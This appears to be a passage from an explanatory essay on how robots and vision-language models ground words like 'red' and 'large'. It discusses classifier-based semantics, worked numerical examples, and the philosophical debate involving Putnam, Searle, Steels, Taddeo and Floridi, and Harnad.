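People's associations also depend on what they have heard. Most of the participants spoke Spanish, and they overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor", apparently because of a popular song, although real tractors are more often green or red. A robot in a Spanish home could share that association only if people who had it wrote the captions it was trained on. Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested colour naming in nine languages and found severe imbalances in favour of English and Chinese, so a robot may apply the English word "red" more reliably than its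 owner's own word for that colour.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that the choice of language model influences how such a model names colours, independently of visual processing. In ColorBench, overall scores correlated more strongly with the size of a model's language part (a rank correlation of 0.74) than with the size of its image encoder (0.53), although the encoders were too similar in size for a firm conclusion.

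A model's answer can even depend more on how often people photograph and describe something than on what the image shows. Wang and colleagues showed models a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs were visible, and the models often answered two. The researchers' test set contains 510 pictures of this sort, including animals in the wrong colours and signs in the wrong shapes, and 650 ordinary ones. They could not count the pictures and captions in each model's training data, so the link to frequency is an inference, but it is hard to think of another reason for these answers.

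### Can a teacher still change the word?

An owner who disagrees with the captions can put examples in the prompt, which leaves the network itself unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe what examples do with the formula

*p*(*A* | *I*, *Q*, *D*) = Σ *p*(*A* | *I*, *Q*, *s*) · *p*(*s* | *I*, *Q*, *D*)

where *A* is the answer, *I* the picture, *Q* the question, *D* the examples, and *s* a way of arriving at an answer, such as recalling what peacocks are like or counting legs. The examples shift the model from one way to another. Suppose it counts only 30 percent of the time and is right 90 percent of the time when it does. It then answers "three" 27 percent of the time. If the examples raise the share of counting to 80 percent, the figure becomes 72 percent. A model that counted correctly only 40 percent of the time could never get beyond 40 percent this way. The experiments fit this, since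 examples helped little where the underlying visual ability was weak.

The researchers gave the models up to 32 examples, balanced so that the models could not copy the most frequent answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed from no examples to 16 for four sizes of the Qwen3-VL model.

| Parameters | Animals in odd colours | Animals in usual colours | Signs in odd shapes | Signs in usual shapes |
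| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | +0.3 | +6.2 | +2.3 | +8.8 |
| 8 billion | +6.7 | +3.3 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| 32 billion | +15.3 | −3.8 | +12.3 | 0 |
| 235 billion | +18.9 | +2.3 | +15.6 | +0.2 |

The two large models improved mainly on the odd pictures, so the examples seem to have made them attend more closely to the images. The smallest model improved mainly on the usual ones, which suggests that it learned only the form of the answer. This is a problem for robots, because the robot model in the *LangForce* experiment is built on the 4-billion-parameter version. A standard vision-language-action model also takes only an instruction and a camera view as input, so a teacher could not supply 16 labelled pictures unless the model had been designed to accept them.

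These examples use colour words in the ordinary way but show pictures that conflict with pretraining. When an owner calls a teal cup "green", the word conflicts with pretraining instead. Wang and colleagues mention earlier studies of that kind, in which the examples label pictures of lions as "dog". Those studies reported that models learn less well from pictures than from text. Wang and colleagues set them aside because a model can solve the task without looking closely, by recognising the lion as usual and swapping the name. An owner often needs only a swapped name, though, and software could do this by replacing "dog" with "lion" in every instruction before the network receives it. Small models may not manage even this from examples. When the researchers shuffled the labels in the prompt, these models answered much as before, so they were hardly using the labels.

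Swapping names can't move a border. If the owner's "green" includes teal but the network's doesn't, no existing English word covers exactly the right colours. The owner needs a small classifier trained on the network's image embeddings, like those of the truck-building agent. Uselis and colleagues' results suggest that this can work well even where the similarity score fails. Classifiers trained on embeddings identified the objects in two-object scenes with 96 to 99 percent accuracy, although CLIP's own matching of text and image confuses such scenes. (A network labelled "random", presumably an untrained one, reached 90 percent on one of the image sets, so part of the credit belongs to the classifier.)

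However, adding a classifier does not change the pretrained model's own meaning for a word, so the robot has two meanings for "green". It uses the owner's meaning to choose a cup, but if it plans or talks through its language model, it will still describe the teal cup as blue. Correcting this would require retraining the network itself, with many more examples than the one per colour that was enough for the Michigan arm.

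### Learning the words together with the movements

A robot can also learn words without a pretrained model. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a robot arm's camera pictures, joint movements and short sentences. The arm performed eight kinds of action on cubes in five colours, and the researchers recorded ten sequences for each of the 40 combinations. The sentences, such as "move red left" and "put green on blue", used a vocabulary of 20 words.

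One part of the network encodes each sentence as ten numbers. Another part, which combines vision and movement, produces its own code while predicting what the arm will see and do. Training penalises any difference between the two codes, so a sentence and the matching behaviour end up with nearly the same one. To carry out an instruction, the network searches for internal values that reproduce the sentence, then generates the pictures and movements that go with them. Unlike CLIP, it does not put sentences and behaviour into one shared space, because the arm can put a red cube on a green one in many ways, depending on where the cubes are.

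The researchers left some combinations out of training and tested the network on them. They also varied the number of colours and actions. For the combinations left out of training, the table gives the average error of the planned pictures and movements, and how often the network found the right sentence for a recorded action.

| Colours and actions | Combinations learned | Planning error | Right sentence |
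| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 8 | 32 of 40 | 0.036 | 71% |
| 5 and 6 | 24 of 30 | 0.049 | 62% |
| 5 and 3 | 12 of 15 | 0.062 | 62% |
| 5 and 8 | 16 of 40 | 0.071 | 52% |
| 5 and 6 | 12 of 30 | 0.089 | 48% |

In the top three rows, each action occurred with four of the five colours on average, and the network still planned better when it had learned more kinds of action. With 32 combinations, it found sentences for new combinations almost as well as for those it had learned (72.5 percent). Learning 12 out of 15 combinations led to much better results than learning 12 out of 30, so the number of combinations is not all that matters. When the network failed, it usually picked the wrong colour or action and carried that out smoothly.

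The codes help explain this. In the largest set, the codes for grasping, moving and stacking were arranged in nearly the same pattern for every colour, so the network could fill in a missing combination from its neighbours. With few actions, each colour had its own arrangement. Uselis and colleagues found something similar in their artificial scenes, where only wide coverage produced a rule that worked for new pairs.

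Vijayaraghavan and colleagues expect that with large vocabularies, the experience a robot needs will grow with the sum of the numbers of colours, actions and so on, not their product. For 100 colours and 100 actions, that would be about 200 lessons instead of 10,000. Their experiment is too small to show this, since 16 combinations, already more than 5 + 8, gave poor results. They trained the network on recordings from a real arm but judged its predictions without having the arm carry them out.

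*Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines a pretrained image network with words learned from scratch. The model learned from pairs of pictures taken before and after an action, with a sentence between them. In part of the training, it predicted one picture from the other and the sentence, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's. This prediction training helped with verbs more than nouns, and most with verbs like "open" that describe a result. In new combinations of verb and object, it multiplied the probability the model gave the right verb by about 1.4. Captioned still pictures may therefore be a reasonable source for "red" and "mug", but a poorer one for "open".

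Researchers can also use robots that learn from scratch to study uses that go against the general pattern. The group in Okinawa behind the cube experiment has since built simulated robots with a form of curiosity. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes how these robots learned from a wide range of verbs, adjectives and objects. OIST's *U-shaped exception-handling performance in robots* (2026) reports a further test in which the researchers swapped the meanings of two tasks. The robots' performance rose, suddenly dropped, and then recovered, as children's does when they start applying a rule to words that are exceptions to it. A teacher who corrected such a robot during the drop might well give up just before it learned the exception.

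## Treating a word's meaning as a classifier

The robots described so far learn "red" in very different ways, but most end up with a classifier, a procedure that takes an object's measurements and scores how well the word fits. Some linguists and computer scientists have proposed that this classifier is what the word means to its user. On that view, two speakers who have learned different classifiers for "red" mean slightly different things by it, and a lesson that changes a speaker's classifier also changes what the word means to that speaker.

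The proposal fills a gap in formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that describes meaning with logic. In the tradition going back to the logician Richard Montague, the meaning of "dog" is its *extension*, the set of all dogs. Larsson (2020), in *Discrete and Probabilistic Classifier-based Semantics*, objects that this leaves a learner with nothing to revise. A theorist could list the right answer for every possible input, but something would still have to produce the list. In philosophy, a word's *intension* is whatever determines which things the word applies to. If the classifier is the intension, it can pick out the dogs and also change with training.

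### One classifier for each word

Kennington and Schlangen (2015), in *Simple Learning and Compositional Application of Perceptually Grounded Word Meanings*, built a working version of this idea. Nine German speakers sat in front of a table with 36 pentomino pieces, which are flat puzzle shapes made of five squares each. A screen marked one piece, and the participant described it aloud as if to a friend. An experimenter who could not see the mark clicked on the piece that seemed to fit. The sessions produced 870 usable descriptions.

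The program trains a separate classifier for every word, using logistic regression:

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

Here *x* is the list of an object's measurements (colour, position on the table, number of edges), *w* holds a weight for each measurement, and *b* is a constant. The result, between 0 and 1, measures how well the word fits the object. For each word in a description, the program uses the piece the participant meant as a positive example and a randomly chosen other piece as a negative one. Some of these negative examples are wrong, as in Matuszek's program, but Kennington and Schlangen point out that they only have to be right more often than not.

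Every classifier receives all the measurements, so nobody has to specify that "grün" (green) is a colour word. Training has to push the irrelevant weights towards zero, which it mostly did. The classifier for "grün" responded to green, and the one for "Ecke" (corner) responded to positions near the corners. The responses were somewhat blurred because the training pieces did not cover every combination of colour and shape.

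To interpret a phrase, the program applies each word's classifier to every object on the table and divides each score by the sum of that word's scores. It then averages each object's results over the words and chooses the object with the highest average.

Suppose someone asks for "the large red block". The experiment did not measure size, so these classifiers are made up. "Large" has a weight of 1 per centimetre of width and a constant of −6. "Red" has a weight of 0.05 on the camera's red reading, −0.05 on its green reading, and a constant of −5. All three objects fit "block" equally well.

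| Object | Share for "large" | Share for "red" | Share for "block" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red block, 6.5 cm | 37% | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Red block, 4 cm | 7% | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| Blue block, 9 cm | 56% | 0.1% | 33% | 30% |

The program picks the right block, but the blue block scores as well as the small red one, although it is clearly not red. If the larger red block were only 5 cm wide, it would average 34.4 percent and the blue block 34.8 percent, so the program would choose blue. Averaging lets a very good fit to one word make up for a complete failure to fit another.

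Multiplying the words' scores avoids this. The 5 cm red block would then get 69 percent and the blue one less than 1 percent. Kennington and Schlangen's (2025) review of ten years of such work, *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, describes the model as multiplying the scores. But with multiplication, a single badly trained classifier can rule out the right object. Because speech recognition was so poor in 2015, averaging was probably the safer choice then.

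The speech recogniser made about 65 errors for every 100 words, and the program had fewer than 800 training examples. The program still chose the right piece up to 65 percent of the time from about 32 that the camera software had detected, compared with 3 percent for guessing. It also worked word by word, and the right piece tended to move up the ranking as a description went on, so a robot could start narrowing its search before the speaker had finished.

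A second type of classifier handles words such as "über" (above) by scoring pairs of objects on the distance and direction between them. For each pair, the program multiplies the probability that one object is the target, the probability that the other is the landmark, and the score for the relation. This worked substantially better than ignoring the relation.

The model could not handle "not red" or "all the red ones". It also learned "left" as a region of the table, so it could not interpret "the cross in the top-right corner on the left". A phrase like "sort of green" is awkward for any method that combines separate word scores, because "sort of" does not describe an object by itself. *Composing and Embedding the Words-as-Classifiers Model of Grounded Semantics* (Moro, Black and Kennington, 2019) compared several ways of combining words, using three types of classifier, and concluded that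 the existing methods need expanding.

Models have had more success with single words. *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model* (Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington, 2015) replaced the hand-picked measurements with the output of a pretrained image network and added each object's position. On two large collections of real photographs, the model was competitive with the best systems of the time. The 2025 review also describes a robot that often learned a word from one use, helped by several camera frames of the object.

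If an owner teaches a pretrained robot their own meaning of "green" by adding a classifier, the robot's language model keeps the old meaning. In their review, Kennington and Schlangen suggest feeding the classifiers' weights into the language model's representation of each word and retraining the classifiers at intervals. They have tried only a small part of this. They trained a classifier for each word on 100 pictures that showed it and 300 that did not, then multiplied the weights into the word representations of a small language model. The model's scores on two text-only tests rose from 0.78 to 0.81 and from 0.49 to 0.56. The second test has two possible answers, so the model went from chance to slightly above it, which is weak evidence for the larger plan.

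### A meaning that each exchange can revise

Larsson expresses the same idea in Type Theory with Records, a logical notation in which a word's meaning is a structured record, like a form with labelled fields. Larsson's example is a game in which one player places objects on a square surface and the other judges whether they are to the right.

The second player's record for "right" has four fields. One holds the classifier's parameters, which are two weights (0.800 and 0.010) and a threshold (0.090). Another lists what the situation must supply, which is an object that both players are attending to and a reading of its position. The last two hold a rule that turns the utterance into a claim about that object and the classifier that checks the claim.

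The first player puts down an object with the position reading (0.900, 0.100) and says "right". The second player interprets this as the claim that the object is to the right, then checks it. The score is 0.900 × 0.800 + 0.100 × 0.010 = 0.721, well above the threshold, so the second player says "okay". Because interpreting and checking are separate steps, a player can understand a claim and still think it false, and those are the cases it can learn from.

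Suppose the next object has the reading (0.05, 0.40). Its score is 0.044, below the threshold of 0.09, so the second player would not call it "right", but the first player does. With a step of 0.05, the textbook rule for updating such a classifier adds 0.05 times the reading to the weights, making them 0.8025 and 0.030, and lowers the threshold by 0.05 to 0.040. The object now scores 0.052 and counts as being to the right. An object at (0.06, 0) now counts too, although the players have never discussed it and the old classifier would have rejected it.

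Larsson's agents can store earlier judgements and reuse them, but because of that side effect, a stored judgement may no longer agree with the retrained classifier. To be safe, an agent would have to delete or recheck every judgement that the change might affect. A household robot would face this problem whenever it looked up where it had last seen a red cup after somebody had corrected its use of "red".

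### Two teachers and one cup

If the classifier is the meaning, then what a robot means by "red" depends on how people taught it. The argument goes as follows:

1. What "red" means to a speaker is the classifier that the speaker has learned for it.
2. The learning procedure, the feature space and the training examples together determine the classifier.
3. Two speakers with the same procedure and the same feature space can receive different examples.
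4. Some differences in the examples lead to classifiers that disagree about an object.

It follows that two speakers who are built exactly alike can mean different things by "red".

A calculation shows how easily the classifiers can disagree. Anna and Ben each own the same model of robot, which uses the Michigan arm's nearest-neighbour classifier with σ set to 30 and counts the three closest examples. Every object has a red reading of 200 and a blue reading of 40, so only the green reading varies, and objects with higher green readings look more orange.

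| Green reading | What Anna tells her robot | What Ben tells his robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | red | red |
| 75 | red | (not shown) |
| 95 | (not shown) | orange |
| 130 | orange | orange |

Both robots see a cup with a green reading of 85. For Anna's robot, the two red examples have votes of 0.95 and 0.32 and the orange one has 0.32, so it calls the cup red by 1.27 to 0.32. For Ben's robot the totals are reversed, so it calls the cup orange. The type of classifier makes little difference. Logistic regression, trained for long enough on the same examples, would put the border about halfway between the closest red and orange examples, at 102.5 for Anna's robot and 67.5 for Ben's.

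Anna and Ben may agree about what counts as red even though their robots don't. If both think that red ends somewhere between 75 and 95, each would accept all of the other's labels, and their robots differ only because different objects happened to be on the table. More lessons would then make the robots' classifications more alike. But if Anna's red extends to 100 and Ben's stops at 70, more lessons would make each robot match its owner more closely, and the robots would keep disagreeing.

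The first case seems more like unfinished learning than a difference in meaning. But if the classifier literally is the meaning, there is no distinction between the two cases, because only the current classifier counts. The claim that the classifier is the meaning, the first in the list, is the one people dispute, and even its supporters do not treat the classifier as the whole of a word's meaning. Larsson, Ghanimifard and Dobnik (2016), in *Compositionality for Classifiers*, call perceptual meaning one important aspect of meaning, which they want to connect to the logical side that linguists usually study. Someone who knows the word "red" can also infer, for example, that a red cup is coloured.

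### Large mugs and large trucks

The border of "red" can stay in roughly the same place for cups and cars, but the border of "large" moves with the kind of object. Linguists call the kind that a speaker judges an object against the *comparison class*. The classifier for "large" in the example above had a fixed border at 6 cm, so it would label nearly every mug and every truck large.

Fernández and Larsson (2014), in *Vagueness and Learning*, worked out a classifier for "tall" that takes the comparison class into account. It needs to know what kind of thing the object is and how high it is, *h*. For each kind *c* it has a threshold μ(*c*), and because people don't draw the line at an exact height, it treats the threshold as uncertain, with a standard deviation σ(*c*). The probability that the object counts as tall is the probability that its height exceeds the threshold:

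*p*(tall) = ½ · [1 + erf((*h* − μ(*c*)) / (σ(*c*) · √2))]

where erf is the error function, which turns a distance from the middle of a bell curve into a probability. The result is ½ for an object exactly at the threshold and approaches 1 well above it.

The agent computes the threshold from the heights that it has heard people call tall, using a formula that came out best among the threshold models in an earlier experiment on human judgements:

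μ = max − 0.29 · (max − min)

If people have called humans of 1.75, 1.80, 1.87, 1.90 and 1.92 metres "tall", the threshold for the word is 1.87 metres. With σ at 0.05, a man of 1.88 metres is tall with probability 0.58. If the agent then hears someone use "tall" for a person of 1.72 metres, the threshold falls to 1.862 metres and the probability that the man is tall rises to 0.64.

The same formulas can handle "large". Suppose people have called mugs of 11, 12 and 13 cm large, and trucks of 9, 12 and 16 metres. With σ at 0.5 cm for mugs and 1 metre for trucks (these numbers are made up too), the robot judges as follows:

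| Object | Threshold for its kind | Probability that it is large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mug, 12 cm | 12.4 cm | 20% |
| Mug, 13 cm | 12.4 cm | 88% |
| Truck, 13 m | 14.0 m | 17% |
| Truck, 15 m | 14.0 m | 85% |

A 13 cm mug is large, but a 13 metre truck is not. The robot has to recognise mugs and trucks before it can judge their size, so if it mistakes one kind of object for another, it can also misapply "large".

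After the agent hears that someone of 1.72 metres is tall, the threshold rule gives that same person only a 0.2 percent probability of being tall. This happens because the rule takes the top of the range from heights that people have already called tall. Taking the range over all the people the agent has seen would probably work better. The rule is also sensitive to extremes. If the agent hears that a basketball player of 2.20 metres is tall and stores the height under "human", the threshold rises to 2.07 metres, and nobody else it has met counts as tall.

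Fernández and Larsson say that experiments should settle which formula is right, and that it may differ from word to word. Their more lasting contribution is to separate the rule shared by all kinds, which compares the size with a threshold, from the threshold itself, which the robot has to learn for each kind.

A speaker can also mean "large" relative to the objects in view. If both mugs on a table are small, someone who asks for "the large mug" usually wants the bigger one. Kennington and Schlangen's method handles this with almost no extra machinery, because it compares each object's score with those of the others. The fixed classifier gives very low scores to mugs of 4 and 3 cm, but the bigger one still receives 72 percent of the total. Fernández and Larsson do not settle how the general standard and the local one interact.

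### The objection from Putnam

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what is in a speaker's head is not enough to determine what the speaker's words mean. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ, which looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750, before chemists could tell the two liquids apart, a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth would have had the same thoughts about "water" and accepted the same samples. They would therefore have had the same classifier for the word, but according to Putnam, the person on Earth meant H₂O by it and the duplicate meant XYZ.

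Putnam also gave the example of elms and beeches, which he could not tell apart. He would have had the same classifier for both words, but he still meant elms by "elm", because other people can tell the trees apart and the rest of us rely on them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and compared such words to a steamship, which takes many people to operate.

Putnam thought the point also applied to adjectives like "red". If so, a badly taught robot that fetches an orange cup when someone asks for a red one still means red by the word, but is wrong about which things are red. In the same way, Archimedes would still have meant gold by the Greek word for gold if he had mistaken a similar-looking metal for it.

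On the literal classifier view, "red" for the robot means whatever its classifier accepts, so the orange cup *is* red in the robot's sense, and the robot can hardly ever be wrong. Its teacher could not correct it, only switch it to a different language. Anna's and Ben's robots would not be disagreeing about the cup, because each would be talking about its own owner's red. These consequences seem to me reason enough to reject the literal version.

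The literal version probably has to go for this reason alone.

The objection applies only partly to colours, though. Water has a hidden composition, discovered by chemists, that can settle whether a doubtful sample is water, but red things share no such composition. Putnam allowed that when a word's examples share no hidden structure, what the word applies to depends on their superficial features, so the community mostly determines what counts as red. But the community does not settle every case. The ten people who labelled George's images disagreed with its training labels mostly where one colour shades into the next. A robot that calls a clearly orange cup red is wrong, but there may be no right answer for the cup the two robots disagree about.

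A robot taught a word very badly may not have learned it at all. Putnam held that a speaker has to meet a minimum standard to count as having a word. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has failed to acquire the word "tiger", rather than formed a mistaken belief about tigers. By that test, a robot whose teacher tied "red" to a shape has not learned the English word, so it is not wrong about red. It may still have a word that works well between it and its teacher.

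### A speaker's classifier and the shared standard

Putnam concluded that the problem of meaning is two problems, how a community fixes what a word applies to and what an individual has to know to use it. Defenders of classifiers can accept this and claim to explain only the second. The robot's classifier is then its current estimate of how people use "red", and that shared use is the standard for judging whether the robot is wrong. Its teacher can correct it, as can other people such as its owner's friends, and a correction moves the estimate closer to the shared use.

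This fits the classifier theorists' work better than the literal version does. Larsson (2016), in *Language, Perception and Interaction*, asks how people learn and agree on the meanings of their words. He treats symbol grounding as a side effect of communicative grounding, in which people make sure they have understood each other. In the left-or-right game, players do this by saying "okay", and an objection would show them that their classifiers differ. The threshold for "tall" is even more plainly an estimate of other people's usage, since the agent computes it entirely from heights that others have called tall.

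However, that agent trusts everyone equally, so it doesn't defer to experts in the way Putnam describes. Fernández and Larsson acknowledge this simplification and cite evidence that children learning words pay more attention to reliable speakers. A robot could similarly give each speaker a weight, so that a jeweller's use of "gold" counted for more than a child's.

Separating the two also changes the conclusion of the argument about training. Training determines which objects a robot picks out when it hears "red" and which ones it calls red, but not what "red" means in English. The robots that Anna and Ben taught differ in meaning only in the sense that each has its own estimate of what the shared word means.

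The reply leaves open whose usage is the standard. If an owner calls teal cups green and guests call them blue, a robot that only the owner corrects will learn to call them green, which the guests will consider wrong. The robot could keep a separate classifier for each person, or one for the household and one for everybody else. The classifier account gives no reason to prefer any of these options, so the people who build and own the robot have to choose.

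Even perfect corrections may not be enough to teach a robot a word like "gold". A robot that judges by camera could agree with its teacher about every ring on the table and still accept gilded brass, because its features don't distinguish it from gold. The robot would have to rely on someone who can tell them apart, as Putnam did with "elm".

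## The claim that robots have solved the symbol grounding problem

Even if a robot's classifier for "red" matches its owner's use of the word perfectly, someone can still ask whether the word means anything to the robot. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what’s next?*, argued that some robots had solved this problem. His argument is serious despite the provocative title, but it excludes every robot that learned its words from a human teacher.

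### What a robot has to do for itself

Steels calls a symbol grounded if the system has a method, such as a classifier, for deciding which objects it applies to. By that definition, robots have had grounded symbols for decades. In the early 1970s, the robot Shakey could follow an instruction to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But Shakey's designers had worked out how "big" and "pyramid" should correspond to sensor readings and programmed this in. Steels accepts that critics of AI had a point here, because the meanings came from the designers.

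Steels concluded that teaching robots words had not solved the symbol grounding problem and never would, because it only moves the problem. A taught robot finds its own way of recognising red things, but a person has arranged the scene, picked the examples and counterexamples, and taken the word "red" from a language that already exists.

His alternative is the colour guessing game, which his group had moved from simulation onto humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. The robots play it at a table of colour samples, again starting without categories or words. Steels uses the success rate to judge whether this works. The robots succeed nearly every time, whereas robots without coordinated categories would succeed only by chance.

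These robots do more for themselves than a taught robot does, since nobody tells them a word or where one colour ends and the next begins. But the experimenters still wrote the script of the game, programmed the robots to play it and put the samples on the table. Steels points out that the robots draw fine distinctions among blues if all the samples are blue. He objected to teaching partly because a person sets up the world for the robot, but a person also does so in these experiments.

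Elsewhere in the same chapter, Steels sets a higher standard. He writes that the grounding problem counts as solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how individuals come to choose the meanings they find worthwhile. He discusses a drawing of a double-decker bus by a four-year-old called Monica, who drew what mattered to her about buses. She put the conductor and the ticket machine in the middle and made the windows bigger towards the front, where children like to sit.

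I don't think the colour game meets that standard. A robot that points at the wrong sample only loses a little of its score, and it didn't choose colour as something worth talking about. A robot that had to find its charging station by colour would be a better case, because telling colours apart would be useful to it outside the game.

Other researchers doubted the claim on narrower grounds. In the discussion printed with the chapter, Lawrence Shapiro remarked that people could play the game sitting around a table, which made it unclear what the robots' bodies contributed. Steels answered that the game still needs eyes and pointing, and that bodies matter more in his group's experiments on "my left" and "your left". The colour game has only labels for things, and Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, thought the step from such labels to relations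 between symbols most needed research.

### A man inside the robot

The best-known argument that no such robot could mean anything is Searle's (1980), which predates Harnad's problem. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle imagines being locked in a room with Chinese texts and English rules for matching some Chinese characters with others. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing that Searle lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

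Some critics replied that the computer should be inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still only matches symbols by rule.

In the colour game, the man in the robot receives four rows of three numbers, and one of the rows is marked. He puts each row through a formula and looks in his files for a list that scores highest for the marked row but not for the others. He then copies out the string written beside that list, "wabo". Later he receives a slip and adds 0.1 to a figure in the file. The robot plays the game well, but the man never finds out that the game involves colours or another robot. The same applies to the Michigan arm, since a man with a pencil could work out its nearest-neighbour votes.

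Steels takes Searle to be asking for a special biological substance, and replies that systems don't depend on what they are made of. For example, money survived the overnight replacement of the franc by the euro. This reply misses Searle's main point, which is that running a program could never be enough for understanding, whatever the machine is made of. Searle allows that Martians with brains made of different stuff might understand things, and even that people might build a machine that does.

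A better reply starts from Searle's concession that the robot version adds causal relations with the outside world, which a program by itself doesn't have. Grounding is supposed to supply just those relations. The man receives numbers only after the camera has turned light into numbers, so he stands in for the part of the robot that comes after its contact with the world. The numbers still measure the colour of a sample, even though he doesn't know that they do.

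Whether this is enough depends on what one means by "meaning for the system". If it means that the symbol guides what the robot does with red things, the man's ignorance doesn't matter. If it means that the robot understands "red", Searle's argument still has force, even when the robot has a camera. Critics reply that the whole system understands, though the man doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise all the rules and still understand nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) draw the same distinction in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They read Searle as asking about understanding, and Harnad as asking whether a system's symbols can be meaningful without an outside interpreter, whether or not the system understands anything.

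### No meaning from outside

Steels objected to taught robots because people supply the meanings. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi had already turned that objection into a general test, the *zero semantical commitment condition*. To solve the problem, a robot must start without any built-in meanings, and nobody may supply them later. It may have sensors, memory, motors and learning procedures, as long as none of these brings meaning with it. They checked eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and found that none met the condition.

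They applied the test strictly. One robot learned by trial and error with rewards, and it failed the test because the programmer had decided what counted as success. Another recorded its distance from an object over time and grouped its movements by the shape of the resulting curve. It failed because the programmer had provided the coordinate system. Evolving the robots wouldn't help, since the programmer writes the formula that determines which ones survive.

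The table applies the same reasoning to the robots in the earlier sections, which Taddeo and Floridi did not assess.

| Ingredient | Example | Result under the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera, memory, learning procedure | All the taught robots | Allowed |
| Features that the designers chose | Colour, size and shape in the Michigan arm | Fails, built in |
| Groups of words that exclude each other | George's colour words | Fails, built in |
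| Labels and corrections | The Michigan arm and George | Fails, from outside |
| Captions | Robots that use CLIP | Fails, from outside |
| A goal that the programmer set | The colour guessing game | Fails, from outside |

So Steels's robots fail as well, though on fewer counts than the taught ones. Taddeo and Floridi discuss a guessing game that Paul Vogt developed from joint work with Steels. They object that such a game only helps robots share words they have already grounded, and that giving the Chinese–Chinese dictionary to more people doesn't help any of them learn Chinese. This objection is less convincing against Steels's version, because his robots look at the samples as well as hearing words, and their categories develop during the game.

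### Children have teachers too

A child would have trouble meeting this condition. Babies are born with eyes and brains that treat some colours as more alike than others, and their parents supply the word "red", usually with some corrections. Vogt defended his robots by comparing them with infants. Taddeo and Floridi replied that nobody may simply assume that a robot has an infant's capacity for meaning. This is a fair answer to Vogt, but it doesn't explain why infants count as having grounded their words despite these advantages.

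Taddeo and Floridi could say that evolution, unlike a programmer, has no meanings to put in. That would justify allowing evolved eyes, but not teaching by parents. They do permit "educational" resources that aren't semantic, though it is hard to say what sort of lesson that would be. Perhaps an ordinary label qualifies. "Red" means something to the teacher, but the robot receives only a string of letters that turns up with some objects and not with others, and it has to find out what those objects have in common. If such labels are allowed, the taught robots fail on far fewer counts. Taddeo and Floridi clearly don't intend to allow them, because they fail one system for learning from examples that a person had sorted in advance.

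I think the condition is a reasonable test for a different question, namely how meaning could arise where there was none. In one of the eight proposals, a teacher robot passed on its vocabulary to eight learners. Taddeo and Floridi objected that this leaves open how the teacher got its language, and the proposal does fail as an account of the origin of meaning for that reason. But a child who learns "red" at home hasn't explained the origin of language either, and nobody concludes that the child's word is meaningless. Likewise, a robot's words shouldn't count as meaningless because it was taught them, although they may be meaningless for some other reason.

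The condition may also be impossible to meet. Taddeo and Floridi later proposed a solution based on the robot's actions, but at least one published critique argues that it breaks their condition too.

### What Harnad asks for

Harnad never required robots to work without teachers, and his original proposal needed someone to tell the network whether it had the names right. His later writing makes ability the standard. In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad (2023) says that "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and manipulate apples in the world. Once about 1,000 words are directly grounded, definitions can supply the rest.

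By this standard the Michigan arm has directly grounded "orange", since it can find an orange block and pick it up, and it doesn't matter that somebody taught it the word. But Harnad doesn't think that a robot with fifteen words understands any of them. He thinks understanding also involves feeling, because it feels like something to understand a sentence. Even if a robot had every ability that grounding requires, we might not be able to tell whether it felt anything. In his view, grounding is therefore necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions the possibility of a sophisticated robot that has a dog's level of consciousness, including desires and beliefs, but doesn't understand language.

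This explains why Harnad requires so much before crediting a robot with understanding. He would be ready to believe that a robot means what it says if it were autonomous and nobody could tell its abilities from a person's over a lifetime. Both Steels's robots and the taught robots are very far from that.

Language models that learn only from text fail at an earlier point, because none of their words are connected directly to things. In the exchange that prompted Harnad's 2023 comments, an anonymous correspondent suggested that these models are grounded indirectly, through the experience of the people who wrote the text, much as blind people know a lot about colour from what others tell them. Harnad replied that blind people can use these descriptions because they have grounded enough other words through touch, hearing and movement. A text-only model has no grounded words to start from. He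 doesn't think moving from symbols to vectors (the lists of numbers that neural networks compute with) solves the problem either, because vector algebra is also symbol manipulation.

In *Language Writ Large* he still says that ChatGPT does not understand, but he admits that its abilities surprised him and says that nobody can honestly claim to have expected them. He guesses that language on that scale has regularities of its own that partly make up for the missing grounding. He also thinks that a language model would "have a shot at" understanding if it were an autonomous robot that could recognise and handle the things its basic words refer to, and if it came close to human abilities overall.

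### Can a system refer to things without a body?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that Harnad asks for the wrong kind of grounding. They apply his question to neural networks as the *vector grounding problem*, which is whether a network's internal states can be about things in the world or people merely interpret them that way. They identify five things that researchers call grounding. The examples with "red" are mine.

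| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Red" and the red cube |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the system's own sensory or motor states | "Red" and the stored reading (200, 40, 40) |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Red" and "colour" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use and another's | A robot and its owner checking which cups they both call red |
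| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Red" and an entry in a database |

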